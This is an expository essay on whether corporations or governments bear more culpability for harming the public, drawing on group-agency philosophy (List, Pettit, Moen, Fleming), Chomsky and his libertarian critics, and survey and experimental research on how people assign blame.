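# Are Corporations or Governments More Culpable for Harming the Public?

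## What does it mean to call a corporation or a government culpable?

Corporations and governments are among the most powerful organisations in most people's lives, and both have seriously harmed the public. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) mentions both the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which BP's drilling caused, and Britain's Windrush scandal, in which a change of immigration policy infringed the rights of many legal residents. People have long argued over which deserves more blame, corporations or governments. Critics of corporations say that a firm seeking profit has no reason to care about the public, while a government is accountable to the public. Critics of government reply that officials have coercive power no firm has, and that they betray a trust when they do harm.

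In this dispute, a corporation is a business with its own legal identity, normally owned by investors. A government consists of the offices and agencies that make and carry out a state's decisions. The state is the lasting political body that a government acts for. When a government loses an election, the state still owes the money that government borrowed.

### Culpability and its neighbours

Much of the argument makes little progress because "to blame" can mean several things. In *Responsibility for States' Actions*, the philosophers Collins and Lawford-Smith define culpability as committing a wrongful action without an excuse. An excuse leaves the act wrong but makes blame unfair. Their broader term, "responsibility", covers both culpability and obligation, including the duty to repair a harm. An agent can have that duty without being culpable, for instance when no one else is able to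 help, and a culpable agent may not have it because it has no means of repairing the harm.

An example helps to distinguish these. Suppose two cities are the same size, but an investor-owned company supplies the tap water in one and a utility owned and run by the city supplies it in the other. The managers of both utilities learn from laboratory results that contamination in the water will make people ill. To save the cost of treatment, both keep pumping the water and tell nobody, and the same number of people fall ill in each city.

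Both utilities are culpable as the story stands. If nobody could reasonably have looked for the contaminant, each utility would still have caused the illness, but blameless ignorance would excuse it. Whether competition or political necessity can excuse a harm is far more contested. In a second variation, the laboratory results are the same as in the original story, but the company goes bankrupt. It is still culpable but can no longer pay for anyone's treatment, and a national government that played no part in the harm may be the only body able to bring in clean water. That government has a remedial duty even though it is not culpable.

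Accountability is different from culpability. An agent is accountable when others can demand answers from it and impose sanctions on it. A mayor who takes office a week after the poisoning has to answer for the water department, despite having done nothing wrong. A dictator who orders a poisoning and answers to nobody is culpable but not accountable.

Some philosophers count anyone who causes an outcome as its author, while others require that the agent caused it intentionally or had control over it. Collins and Lawford-Smith assume that culpability requires authorship of some kind, and note that the philosopher Carolina Sartorio has argued for culpability without causation. The choice between these views matters especially for governments, because people often blame them for what they failed to prevent.

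### Three comparisons under one question

Someone who asks whether companies or governments are more culpable could be asking whether the same act is any worse when one of them does it rather than the other. The two utilities fit this reading because the contamination, the knowledge, the motive and the number of victims are the same in both cases. The only difference is that a city did it in one case and a company did it in the other.

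The question could also be about how each kind of agent tends to act, such as whether a typical company is more likely than a typical public utility to keep pumping when doing so would save money. Answering it requires evidence of how often each does this, which thinking about two imaginary cities can't provide.

Many people have a third meaning in mind, the total harm each kind of organisation has done. For governments, that includes wars and man-made famines, and for corporations, it includes the harm from tobacco and asbestos.

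A person can consistently think that the city's managers did the worse thing, that companies do such things more often, and that governments have killed more people overall. Total harm is the poorest guide to culpability, since it grows with an agent's size, power and age and includes harms for which the agent had a good excuse. Surgeons, for example, are involved in many more deaths than burglars, but that doesn't make them more culpable. An agent's dispositions bear more closely on culpability, but a company that would have poisoned the water and never got the chance has poisoned nobody. Comparing the same act by a company and a government comes closest to the strict meaning of "culpable", although even matched acts can still differ. The company's savings go to its investors while the city's go into the public budget, and anyone who thinks this matters will deny that the two acts are the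 same.

### Why blame the organisation as well as the people in it?

The account so far treats the utilities themselves as wrongdoers. One could reply that particular managers read the laboratory results and put money first, so the blame belongs to them. List calls this view individualism. It holds that only human beings are proper targets of blame, and that once each person has had their share, none is left for the organisation. Collectivists hold that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, in the extreme case even if none of its members is.

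Collectivists often start from the 1987 sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry travelling from Zeebrugge to Dover, in which almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company, Townsend Thoresen, had very bad safety standards and was sloppy at every level. Yet no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths, and the law did not treat the company as something that could be responsible. List calls this a "responsibility gap", in which a serious harm occurs but too little blame can be assigned for it.

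List is a collectivist but rejects the argument that a company must bear the remaining blame when the individual shares do not add up. Morality may simply have gaps, and expecting a guilty party behind every one may be wishful thinking. Suppose that pedestrians converge on a town centre in a way nobody could have foreseen, and people are hurt in the resulting stampede, although no pedestrian, police officer or council did anything wrong. Nobody would invent a collective culprit called "the crowd". An individualist can say the same about the ferry. The collectivist therefore has to state what makes anything a fit target for blame, and show that a ferry company, unlike a crowd, has it.

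In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Pettit uses a toy robot to explain what makes something an agent. When the robot sees a bottle lying on its side, it sets the bottle upright. Pettit counts the robot as an agent because it has a purpose, forms mostly reliable representations of its surroundings, and acts on its purpose in light of them. A corporation does the same through its decision-making structure. Critics object that a corporation is only a web of contracts, like a market, and that nobody thinks a market literally does things. Pettit replies that animals and trees both consist of cells, but that doesn't mean animals are no more agents than trees are.

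Unlike the robot, corporations can also commit themselves in words. When the proper officers sign a loan agreement, their signature creates the company's intention rather than reporting one that already existed, so disaffected shareholders cannot claim afterwards that the officers misread what the company intended.

Agency of this basic kind is not enough for blame, or the robot would be blameworthy too. Pettit sets three conditions for an agent to be "fit to be held responsible" for a choice:

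- it is an autonomous agent and faces a choice between options that differ in being good or bad, right or wrong;
- it has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge those options;
- it has the control that it needs to choose on the basis of its judgement.

*Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, an article critical of where this reasoning leads, condenses the conditions to autonomy, normative judgement and self-control, and notes that both sides of the debate appear to accept them. List uses a close variant. He sees no reason why a company could not have procedures for judging whether an action is wrong and for acting on the answer, though whether a given company has them depends on its design. On self-control, a board that considers the safer option and rejects it could plainly have acted otherwise.

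Both water utilities seem to meet the conditions for being held culpable. They received the laboratory results, their managers could weigh illness against money, and nothing stopped them from paying for water treatment.

### A decision that every member rejects

It is doubtful whether a company can be "autonomous", as the conditions require. If its judgements were only its members' judgements added up, it would have no judgements of its own. Pettit replies with the example of a worker-owned firm whose members must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to go ahead if, and only if, a majority answers yes to each of three questions: is the danger serious, would the guard work, and is the loss of pay bearable? For simplicity, three workers represent the whole firm.

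| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm, reasoning from the three premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Each worker rejects one premise and therefore opposes the sacrifice. But each premise gets two of the three votes, so the chair declares that the firm will give up the pay rise. If the husbands and wives of the worst-paid workers think this unfair and ask whom to blame, every worker can truthfully say that he or she opposed it, because the firm made a decision that none of its members made.

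List gives the same example with three judges and a breach of contract, and stresses that it generalises. He and Pettit proved the underlying theorem, which concerns groups that judge several logically connected propositions. Moen (2023), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, sets out its three conditions on a voting procedure. The procedure must accept any combination of views so long as each member's own views are complete and consistent (universal domain), give every member equal weight (anonymity), and settle each proposition in the same way, looking only at what members think about that proposition (systematicity). No procedure that meets all three can guarantee that the group's own judgements are complete and consistent. The workers' firm gives up systematicity, since the chair settles the pay question by logic and ignores what anyone thinks about pay.

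Dividing a group's blame among its members raises other problems. When a motion passes by a wide margin, no single vote changed the result, so if people are to blame only for the difference they made, nobody is to blame, including the motion's enthusiastic supporters. List thinks a subtler test could cover these supporters, for example one under which people are responsible if their vote was a necessary part of some set of votes sufficient for the result. That test still wouldn't make the workers responsible, because none of them voted for the result.

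Collectivists hold that an organisation's members can also be to blame, whether for carrying out its decision, for authorising it, or for designing the organisation so badly that the decision was likely. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* gives the collectivist position on the oil spill, which is that BP's blame neither entails nor rules out blame for any particular member. Whether ordinary shareholders and citizens share in the guilt is a separate question.

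### Moen's objection

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it creates a group mind. Worker B thinks the danger is serious and the guard useless. If B cares most about the pay, B can falsely answer no to the question about danger. A has already said no, so a majority now denies the danger and the workers keep the pay rise. C could get the same result with the same false answer, and A could do it by denying that the guard works. Any one of the three could therefore have stopped a decision that all three opposed.

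If none of the workers votes strategically to keep the money, Moen infers that they have "reason-oriented" preferences, meaning they care more that the firm adopts their view of some premise than that it reaches their preferred conclusion. Workers with "outcome-oriented" preferences would have voted differently and kept the money. Whoever sets the agenda can also change the result, because a chair who puts only the pay question to the vote gets a unanimous no. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that every voting procedure short of dictatorship is open to manipulation once there are three or more possible outcomes. Moen also argues from parsimony that we should credit a system with no more of a mind than we need to explain its behaviour. Since the members' aims explain the vote, Moen concludes that the group's mind is at best a useful fiction. In *Against Corporate Responsibility*,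 Moen (2024) extends this argument to blame, arguing that members are responsible for what the group does because they control what it comes to think.

This is a persuasive account of how committees work, but it is less convincing about blame. B honestly answered a question of fact. B had some control over the result, since lying would have changed it. But culpability requires a wrong, and having that control hardly shows that B did wrong by telling the truth.

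Much also depends on what the members know. Moen can allow for workers who are unsure how the others will vote, because someone who cares only about the pay can deny a premise as a precaution. But a worker who does not realise that the chair will deduce the pay decision from the other three answers has no reason to lie about any of them, and Pettit's version of the story allows for such workers. Many people in large organisations fill in their part of a form without knowing how it will be used. The theorem shows that this can produce a decision nobody wanted, but how often it does is an empirical question.

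Comparing the two water utilities does not require settling this argument, because managers in both cities knew what was in the water. Even if Moen is right, there are guilty people at each utility, and the comparison becomes one between a company's executives and a city's officials. The idea of group agency is more useful in cases like the ferry, where knowledge and carelessness are spread across an organisation and no one person has enough of either to be culpable.

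### Fit for blame, but exempt?

Other critics are willing to grant that corporations meet Pettit's conditions for moral responsibility. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* separates Pettit's claim that corporations are fit for moral responsibility from his conclusion that we should therefore hold them responsible, and disputes only the conclusion. It argues that blaming corporations achieves nothing useful that we could not achieve without it, and that doing so conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. Hasnas (2012) had reached a similar conclusion, that corporate moral responsibility is ethically acceptable only where it has no practical significance. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* argues that if Pettit's conditions are correct and corporations satisfy them, a liberal democracy ought to give corporations the vote.

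List has an answer to the worry about votes, though his argument is about corporate rights in general. Some rights belong to a being because it matters in itself, and List argues that a being can matter in that way only if it is conscious or could become so. A company has no conscious experience. It can still have rights, such as the right to own property or make contracts, where granting them serves people (and perhaps animals). A company can therefore have duties and bear guilt without having a right to vote.

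The critics have a stronger case on usefulness, since a regulator can fine a company or take away its licence without believing that it is guilty of anything. Pettit worries that people could then set up an organisation so that harm gets done and every individual has an excuse. List proposes that the law should require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show that they have the procedures that make them fit for responsibility before they get a charter or a licence. Under this proposal, Townsend Thoresen should not have been allowed to run a ferry if it failed to meet the conditions for responsibility.

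But the objection is only about what we should do to corporations, which is closer to accountability than to culpability. A party can be guilty even if there are good reasons never to punish it. Unlike these critics, Hess (2025), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, treats what firms owe to those around them as essentially a question of moral responsibility.

### Do states pass the same test?

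Pettit treats business corporations as one kind of corporate body, alongside clubs, churches, universities and states, and says his argument applies to all of them. List also counts states as group agents. He points out that game-theoretic models of the Cold War often treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players with goals and beliefs, much as economists treat firms.

States are nonetheless a harder case. Many constitutions deliberately set courts, legislatures and executives against one another, and states divided in this way seem unlikely to have a single mind. Moen's example is the French constituent assembly of 1789–1791, which had three factions of roughly equal size. One majority believed that a legislature with two chambers would be stabilising. A different majority believed that France should have two chambers if they would be stabilising. Yet a majority opposed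 having two chambers, and the assembly voted only on that question, so it chose a single chamber. Anyone who treats the assembly as an agent has to attribute to it a set of reasons that most of its members did not share. Moen's simpler explanation is that the reactionaries and the radicals both wanted a single chamber, for opposite reasons, and the agenda allowed them to get it. Moen agrees with the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and extends the point to every group of this sort.

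This argument does less to separate governments from companies than it first appears to. A company's board also votes and has factions and an agenda, so if the argument shows that a parliament is not a single agent, it shows the same of a board. Moreover, agencies that closely resemble firms do much of what governments do to people. The city's water utility has managers, a budget and a laboratory, and it can take in evidence and act on it even when the city council is fighting with the mayor. For many harms, we can therefore ask whether the agency is culpable without deciding whether the whole state is a unified agent.

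The other difficulty is that people disagree about who the state is. Collins and Lawford-Smith list candidates that include the leader alone, the elected government, the whole legislature, the citizens collectively, and something over and above all the people involved. Whether the state is an agent depends on which candidate is right. If the state is its leader, for example, then it is an agent simply because the leader is a human being.

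If the state is its citizens, whether they count as a group agent depends largely on how demanding one's theory of group agency is. Pettit and David Schweikard require the members to act jointly in setting common goals, forming the judgements that guide the group, and deciding who will act for it. Acting jointly means that each member intends that they do the thing together, intends to do his or her own part, believes that the others intend to do theirs, and intends it because of that belief. Voters might just about meet these conditions when they elect a government, but in doing so they arguably hand over all the goal-setting and judging to somebody else.

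The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has a broader view, on which citizens commit themselves to one another through habit, by paying taxes, voting and obeying the law. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe two objections. First, habit may not amount to commitment, just as people can go on a few dates without committing to a relationship. Second, millions of citizens cannot keep track of what the others are doing, as members of a small group can.

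A middle position identifies the state with the executive, legislature, judiciary and public service, which leaves out ordinary citizens. Collins and Lawford-Smith also raise a more radical idea, that being part of the state depends on causal influence over office-holders. Multinational corporations and foreign media would then belong to the state, and Rupert Murdoch might be a major member of several states. This would make it hard even to ask whether corporations or governments are worse, because some corporations would also be part of the state.

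### Moral agents or legal persons

We can hold states responsible without settling whether they are moral agents. *Moral agents and legal persons* (Fleming, 2017) distinguishes two theories of state responsibility. The agential theory, which dominates in philosophy, political theory and international relations, holds that states can be responsible because they are moral agents much like human beings. The functional theory, which prevails in international law, holds that they can be responsible because they are legal persons for whom individuals act, as a lawyer acts for a client. Fleming favours the functional theory, partly because it avoids the usual objections to corporate moral agency, and suggests that states could be "moral principals" instead of moral agents.

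Fleming, in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, traces the idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who observed that a church, a hospital or a bridge can have a representative. Although a bridge has no will and cannot speak, it can have rights and obligations if somebody has the authority to act in its name. Fleming reads Hobbes's state the same way, as a character that an actor has to play, and this explains how a treaty can still bind a country long after the government that signed it has gone.

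Responsibility of this kind is quite different from guilt. Fleming acknowledges that the people who bear its burdens have often done nothing to deserve them, such as young Greeks paying for the borrowing of past governments, or Iraqis paying for a dictator's war. He thinks the practice can be legitimate in politics even though it would be unjust between individuals. In Collins and Lawford-Smith's terms, the responsibility this theory assigns to the state looks more like a remedial duty than culpability. A bridge can owe money without having done wrong, and if the state is like the bridge, the culpable parties are the officials who acted in its name.

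The functional theory also fits companies, since a company is a legal person that acts through its officers. Under this theory, strict culpability belongs to the managers of the water company and the city, not to the organisations themselves. Under the agential theory, both organisations are culpable. The two sides differ only when someone mixes the theories, treating the company as a villain with a will of its own and the government as a legal form through which various people act, or the reverse.

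As List notes, many jurisdictions recognise corporate liability in civil and even in criminal cases, whereas international law does not hold states criminally responsible. Fleming (2020) thinks the functional theory helps to explain why it does not, and asks in *Leviathan on trial* whether those who regard states as corporate moral agents should accept that states can be criminals too. The current difference in how the law treats companies and states is a fact about legal practice, and does not show that companies are capable of guilt and states are not.

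Agency alone therefore gives no reason to rank either corporations or governments as more culpable. Both can meet Pettit's conditions, and the main objections to group agency apply to both. Particular organisations can still differ in agency. A company that never lets bad news reach its board, or a ministry whose departments cannot act on one another's evidence, may fail the conditions for judgement or control. To that extent, it is a less suitable target for blame than a well-run organisation that did the same damage, and more of the blame falls on the people who set it up that way, or who knew of its faults and let them continue.

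## Why are the two compared, and whom do people blame more?

Both corporations and governments can be guilty of harming the public, so anyone who thinks one is guiltier has to point to a difference between them. Critics of corporations usually cite firms' goals and whom they answer to, while critics of government cite the state's power to coerce people.

### Chomsky's case against corporations

In *Secrets, Lies and Democracy* (1994), a book of interviews, David Barsamian asks the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky whether anything large corporations do has good effects. Chomsky answers that a lot of what they do helps people, but only by accident, because firms are trying to increase their profits and market share. He does not blame bad executives for this. If someone persuaded the head of the insurer Aetna to lobby against letting insurers run American health care, he thinks the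 company would replace him.

Chomsky adds in the same answer that government, too, benefits people by accident. His case therefore can't rest on the profit motive alone and must depend mostly on accountability. In *Chomsky on Gun Control*, an extract from the book, he describes government as the only power structure that is "even partially accountable to the population", and business power as "completely unaccountable". Elsewhere in the book he concedes that he is exaggerating somewhat, since firms pay taxes and have to obey some laws. He also calls business power the main reason government isn't benign. Chomsky is an anarchist who would eventually like to dissolve central government, but for now he wants a stronger federal government in the United States to defend against private power.

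### The libertarian reply

Chomsky's libertarian critics start with the government's legal monopoly on physical force. Mises Daily's *On “Private Tyrannies”* quotes the novelist Ayn Rand against him. She thought this monopoly makes a government different from every private organisation. An employer can stop paying a worker who disobeys, but a government can imprison the worker. Chomsky has compared the state to a cage that people need while a sabre-toothed tiger, the transnational corporation, is loose outside. The article replies that anyone who thinks the tiger is harmless should be free to leave the cage.

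In *Chomsky's Augustinian Anarchism*, which the anarchist think tank C4SS republished, the philosopher Roderick Long disputes the claim about accountability. He argues that a customer can drop a business at any time without persuading anyone else, whereas a voter has to wait years and then win over a majority. He borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which ten thousand people vote on which car they must all buy, so nobody has much reason to find out which is best. Long answers the objection that the rich have more "votes" in a market by arguing that even a poor customer gets something for the money, while a losing voter gets nothing he or she was aiming for.

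This works better for cars than for tap water. A household with one water main can't switch suppliers, and people who live downstream of a factory may never have been its customers.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2013, accepts much of Chomsky's description of the firm but uses it to defend corporations. He argues that a totalitarian government tries to run every part of your life because it cares about every part, while a corporation wants only your money. He coins the word "partialtarian" to describe the corporation's narrower interest. He concedes that tobacco executives should perhaps worry more about the customers they kill, but he thinks the same coldness makes corporations tolerant. Caplan and Chomsky agree that firms are indifferent to most of what happens to people, but they disagree about how bad that is. This indifference is more reassuring to a customer with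 unusual opinions than to someone drinking contaminated water.

The two sides also disagree about who corrupts whom. Mises Daily cites the historian Gabriel Kolko, who argued that large American firms sought federal regulation in the early twentieth century because their mergers had failed to control competition. On this view, big business is dangerous mainly when government gives it power. Long sees no reason to think business influence is the main problem with government, because a monopoly of power invites abuse no matter who directs it.

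The case against corporations has four premises:

- C1. A firm aims at profit, and any good it does the wider public is a by-product.
- C2. A government is at least partly accountable to the whole population.
- C3. A firm is hardly accountable to that population at all.
- C4. Governments do much of their harm because business has power over them.

The case against governments also has four:

- G1. Only a government may lawfully force people to obey it, while a firm needs their agreement.
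- G2. The freedom to leave holds firms to account better than elections hold governments.
- G3. Large firms do much of their harm with powers and privileges that governments give them.
- G4. A government claims to act for the public, so it betrays a trust when it harms the public.

G4 comes from people who think better of government than these libertarians do. Mises Daily calls even democratic government "a criminal enterprise", which nobody would trust in the first place.

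Premises C2, C3 and G2 are only about accountability, not culpability. C2 might even count against governments, because an agent with more reason to consider the public has less excuse for ignoring it. C4 and G3 can both be true, as when a company lobbies for a rule that shuts out its rivals and the legislature passes it.

### What people use the comparison for

A council deciding whether to sell its waterworks needs evidence of whether public or private owners are more likely to let people fall ill. Whether a poisoning is morally worse when a city causes it hardly matters to this decision. Even if it were twice as bad, the council should keep the waterworks if cities poison people a tenth as often as companies do.

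After a poisoning, a court or an inquiry has to establish what the utility knew and did. It may also have to decide whether one kind of organisation deserves a heavier penalty than the other for the same conduct. General tendencies are of little use for this, because even if most private water companies cut corners, the one under investigation may not have. Compensation is a separate matter, since it depends on who has a duty to remedy the harm.

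Chomsky and his critics mostly care about arguments over regulation. The tendencies of both corporations and governments matter in these arguments, since the choice is between an unsupervised firm and a firm supervised by a flawed regulator. The amount of harm matters too, but the relevant amount is the harm that the regulator would cause or prevent. Listing the wars that states have started is therefore a poor argument against a water inspectorate. Likewise, proof that a company is guilty does not show that a regulator would have done better.

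People also compare the two to deflect blame. Chomsky accuses business of doing this through decades of propaganda meant to persuade Americans that government is their enemy. In *Keeping the Rabble in Line* (1994), another interview with Barsamian, he says the media help by keeping corporate power out of view. The political scientist Christopher Hood suggested that politicians can also deflect blame, by handing a public service to a contractor who will be blamed if the service fails. Any of the three comparisons can be used this way, but total harm is especially convenient because an accused company can nearly always find a government that has killed more people, even though this doesn't reduce the company's own guilt.

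### Judging the same misdeed

*We're Willing to Excuse Bad People But Not Bad Companies* (Binns, 2020) describes an experiment by Arthur Jago and Jeffrey Pfeffer that resembles the story of the two water utilities. In it, 506 American adults read invented news items about misdeeds such as dumping insecticide into a lake or failing to pay a plumber. The culprit was a for-profit company, a nonprofit, a family business, a government agency or an individual. Participants judged the misdeeds worse when a for-profit company committed them than when a government agency, a family business or an individual did.

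But they judged the nonprofit as harshly as the company, so the pursuit of profit can't be the whole explanation. Pfeffer thinks that people see organisations as bigger and more powerful than individuals, and therefore as more responsible for what they do. That fits an older experiment, *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (Hans and Ermann, 1989), in which respondents applied a higher standard to a corporation that had harmed its workers than to an individual who had done the same. But Pfeffer's explanation doesn't show why people judged the government agency less harshly, since most people would see an agency as large and powerful too.

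*The Government Receives Moral License to Commit Transgressions When Compared to Other Entities* reports six studies in which people who read about a transgression thought better of the culprit's moral character when it was a government than when it was another kind of entity. The researchers attribute this partly to moral licensing, in which people treat an agent's good deeds as credit against its bad ones, and partly to the values people feel they share with their government. Nationalism did not account for the result. The evidence on blame is weaker. Participants in the first study found the act about equally blameworthy whoever did it, and participants blamed the government less than the corporation only in a near-repeat of that study.

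So Americans seem, if anything, to go easier on a government for the same misdeed. That does not make governments less culpable, because people's blame depends on more than wrongdoing and excuses. Cushman (2008) found that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by the agent's beliefs and desires, but when they assign blame and punishment, they also consider whether the agent caused the harm. When someone tried and failed to cause a harm, people were more lenient if the harm then happened through another cause than if it never happened. Yet a manager who tries and fails to poison a town's water is no less guilty if a burst sewer poisons it the same day.

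Such experiments are more useful for learning what influences people's judgements. If people judge a government leniently because they share its values, that is a reason to distrust their verdict, since shared values don't excuse harm. They may have noticed a real moral difference if they judge it more harshly because it taxed them and gave them no alternative. Establishing that the difference is a moral one still requires an argument, because survey results can't show it.

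### Does profit make people blame more?

*Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies suggesting that Americans see profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society. In the first, participants rated Fortune 500 companies. The more profitable they thought a company was, the worse they assumed it behaved, although expert assessments of the same firms showed the opposite pattern (Jarrett, 2017, *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias*). In another study, participants read about organisations engaged in identical activities and expected more social harm from those labelled "for-profit" than from those labelled "non-profit".

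Jago and Pfeffer, by contrast, found that people judge nonprofits as harshly as firms. They told people exactly what an organisation had done, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked how much harm it was likely to do. The profit motive may therefore affect what people expect of a firm more than how they judge a known act.

It can also affect judgements of a known act, at least when the agent is an individual. In an experiment in *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money*, participants judged people who accepted money to give others electric shocks. Average blame was 62.8 when the person kept the money and 49.5 when it went to charity, a large difference (0.98 standard deviations). Something similar might apply to the two utilities, since only the company's savings enrich investors. But blame also fell as the sum of money rose, whether the person kept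 it or not. Participants apparently thought a large gain partly justified the harm, even when the person who caused the harm kept the money.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues weakened people's belief that profit is harmful by prompting them to consider long-run incentives, such as a firm's need to keep a good reputation. Prompting them to think about the short run changed nothing, which suggests that they were already doing so. This bears on C1 only indirectly, because it shows that people overlook one reason a firm might have to treat the public well, but not how strong that reason is.

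Americans also have a very low opinion of how companies behave. Barcellos and Emett (2025), in *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, surveyed 1,225 adults, who estimated on average that about half of all publicly traded companies engage in misconduct such as financial misreporting, insider trading or tax fraud in any given year. That is far above the documented rates. The true rate is higher than documented because some misconduct goes undetected, but half would still be remarkably high. In follow-up experiments, companies reduced this cynicism by describing responsibilities beyond profit. Companies can publish such statements without changing anything they do, which makes this an easy way to escape blame.

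### When a public service fails

A larger body of research concerns poor service, which is less serious than wrongdoing. In *Are Citizens More Negative About Failing Service Delivery by Public Than Private Organizations?*, Van den Bekerom, van der Voet and Christensen (2020) gave 2,623 Dutch citizens a description of a fictitious local service. They randomised the type of service (public transport, ambulances or public order), the provider (part of the municipality or a private company under contract to it) and the provider's ranking by an independent regulator (17th out of 100, 83rd or not given). Participants then rated the provider from 1 to 6 on statements about its effectiveness, efficiency, fairness and responsiveness.

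Public ownership alone made no significant difference to any of the four ratings. A bad ranking lowered all four by 0.27 to 0.60 points, while a good ranking had no significant effect. The bad ranking also lowered ratings of the public provider more than those of the private one, as these figures from the study's regressions show.

| Rating | Drop for the private company | Drop for the public body | Public score minus private score after the bad ranking |
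|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.52 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| Efficiency | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Responsiveness | 0.34 | 0.46 | −0.01 |

Participants who saw no ranking rated the public provider slightly higher than the private one, so the public provider's steeper fall left it only slightly behind (last column). Each rating has a standard deviation of about one point, so even the efficiency gap is small. Efficiency is also the only rating for which the extra drop is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though Van den Bekerom and colleagues count effectiveness and fairness too, using a looser threshold of 10 per cent.

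People's existing preferences mattered more. Some 57 per cent of participants thought a public body should run the service they had read about, 17 per cent preferred a private company, and the rest had no preference. Among those who preferred a company and saw the bad ranking, the public provider scored about 0.3 points below the private one on effectiveness and fairness and 0.5 points below it on efficiency. Among those who preferred public provision, the two scored about the same. The researchers attributed this to motivated reasoning, in which people give more weight to evidence that suits what they already believe.

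That is plausible, but the data are more limited than the size of the survey suggests. Only about 70 people who preferred private provision read about a badly ranked public provider, and a similar number read about a badly ranked private one. Direct tests of whether their preference magnified the extra penalty are not significant for any of the four ratings. The researchers also asked about preferences at the end of the survey, and the description people had read slightly influenced their answers.

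The pattern also varied by service. Even people who favoured public ownership of transport were harder on a failing public operator, at least over its efficiency, whereas people who favoured public ambulances were more lenient towards a failing public ambulance service. To find out why, the researchers held focus groups with 17 people. Some participants said a public failure is worse because people have no choice of provider or because they have paid for the service through their taxes, reasons close to G2 and G4. Others thought private companies put profit before the public interest, which is essentially C1.

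Earlier work had suggested a more general prejudice against the public sector. In Hvidman and Andersen's *Perceptions of Public and Private Performance* (2016), Danish students assessed a hospital, and those told it was public rated it as less efficient and more burdened by red tape. *Perceptual Bias and Public Programs* (Johnson, Meier and An, 2019) repeated the experiment twice in the United States, where people rated public and private hospitals alike on efficiency, effectiveness, red tape and benevolence. The difference is surprising because Denmark has one of the largest public sectors in the world. In two later experiments with representative samples of Danes, Hvidman found that people can see public providers as less effective but fairer, and that negative views are concentrated in a subgroup. Since the bias appeared in one country but not the other, it is evidence about local experience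 and politics, and very weak evidence about whether public bodies deserve it.

All of these studies measured how well people thought a provider performed. James, Jilke and colleagues, in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, measured blame, and tested Hood's suggestion that contracting out can shift it. They showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged streets in an imaginary town, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much its politicians were to blame. Participants who were not told who maintained the streets gave an average of 75.4. The average was 80.6 among those told that the politicians managed the work themselves, 77.9 among those told that a private firm did, and 76.4 among those told that the local government had given it to a unit of its own.

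James and colleagues conclude that politicians can reduce blame by delegating to managers in an in-house unit but not by hiring a firm, because only the first reduction, from 80.6 to 76.4, was statistically significant. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because their notes report no significant difference between the results for the firm and the in-house unit. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, Seulki Lee and Soojin Kim found that people blamed public actors less when a failed service came from a partnership with a private company than when the government provided it alone. Contracting out may therefore protect politicians from blame in some settings. How it affects their guilt depends on facts that neither experiment varied, such as whether they chose a contractor they knew to be careless or paid too little for the work to be done properly.

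### Big government or big business?

Since 1965, the polling company Gallup has periodically asked Americans whether big business, big labor or big government will be the biggest threat to the country in the future. Government has always come first. In December 2025, according to Gallup's *Perceived Threat From Big Business Growing*, 57 per cent named government, 37 per cent business and 5 per cent labor. Government's lead over business has narrowed since 2016, when 67 per cent named government and 26 per cent business.

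Democrats and independents account for the change. In 2016, 51 per cent of Democrats named government, but by 2025, 56 per cent named business. Republicans have barely moved, and 77 per cent still name government. Axios (2026) reports that Democrats feel more threatened by business when a Republican is president, and that the perceived threat from business tends to rise in recessions. Scandals may also have an effect, as the share naming business reached 38 per cent in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. Some of these shifts could be reasonable responses to events, but any general moral difference between corporations and governments does not depend on the president's party.

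The answer also depends on the options people are given. Gallup put a second version of the question, with "big technology" as a fourth choice, to a separate online sample. Government fell to 45 per cent, while technology got 32 and business 20. Technology companies are businesses too, so slightly more people named some kind of business than named government.

Gallup's question is about future danger to the country, and people can fear an institution because it is powerful without thinking it has done anything wrong. Their answers also don't show what they want done. In January 2026, a month after that poll, Gallup's *Big Business* figures show that 29 per cent of Americans were dissatisfied with the regulation of business and wanted more of it, while 20 per cent wanted less. A year earlier, 21 per cent had wanted more and 26 per cent less.

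## Does seeking profit leave a firm without reason to weigh the public?

The critics' case against corporations relies on the argument that a firm acts for profit (premise C1), so it has no reason to count harm that other people bear. They add that much of the harm a firm does is an external cost of this kind. In the earlier example, the water company keeps the money it saves on treatment, while the people who drink the water fall ill.

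Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "reason" means. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves an agent to act. A legal reason is a duty imposed by law, here on a company's directors. A moral reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, even if it moves nobody and no law mentions it. For example, the fact that contaminated water makes people ill is a moral reason to treat the water.

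The premises are about what a firm wants and who gets hurt. They can show that the firm has no motive to protect outsiders and, with an extra premise about company law, might also show that its directors have no legal duty to do so. They can't show that the illness doesn't matter. A burglar who cares only about money has no motive to consider the householder either, but that lack of motive doesn't excuse the burglary.

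Critics of corporations especially need this distinction, because if a firm had no moral reason to spare the public, it would do nothing wrong by harming people and so would not be culpable.

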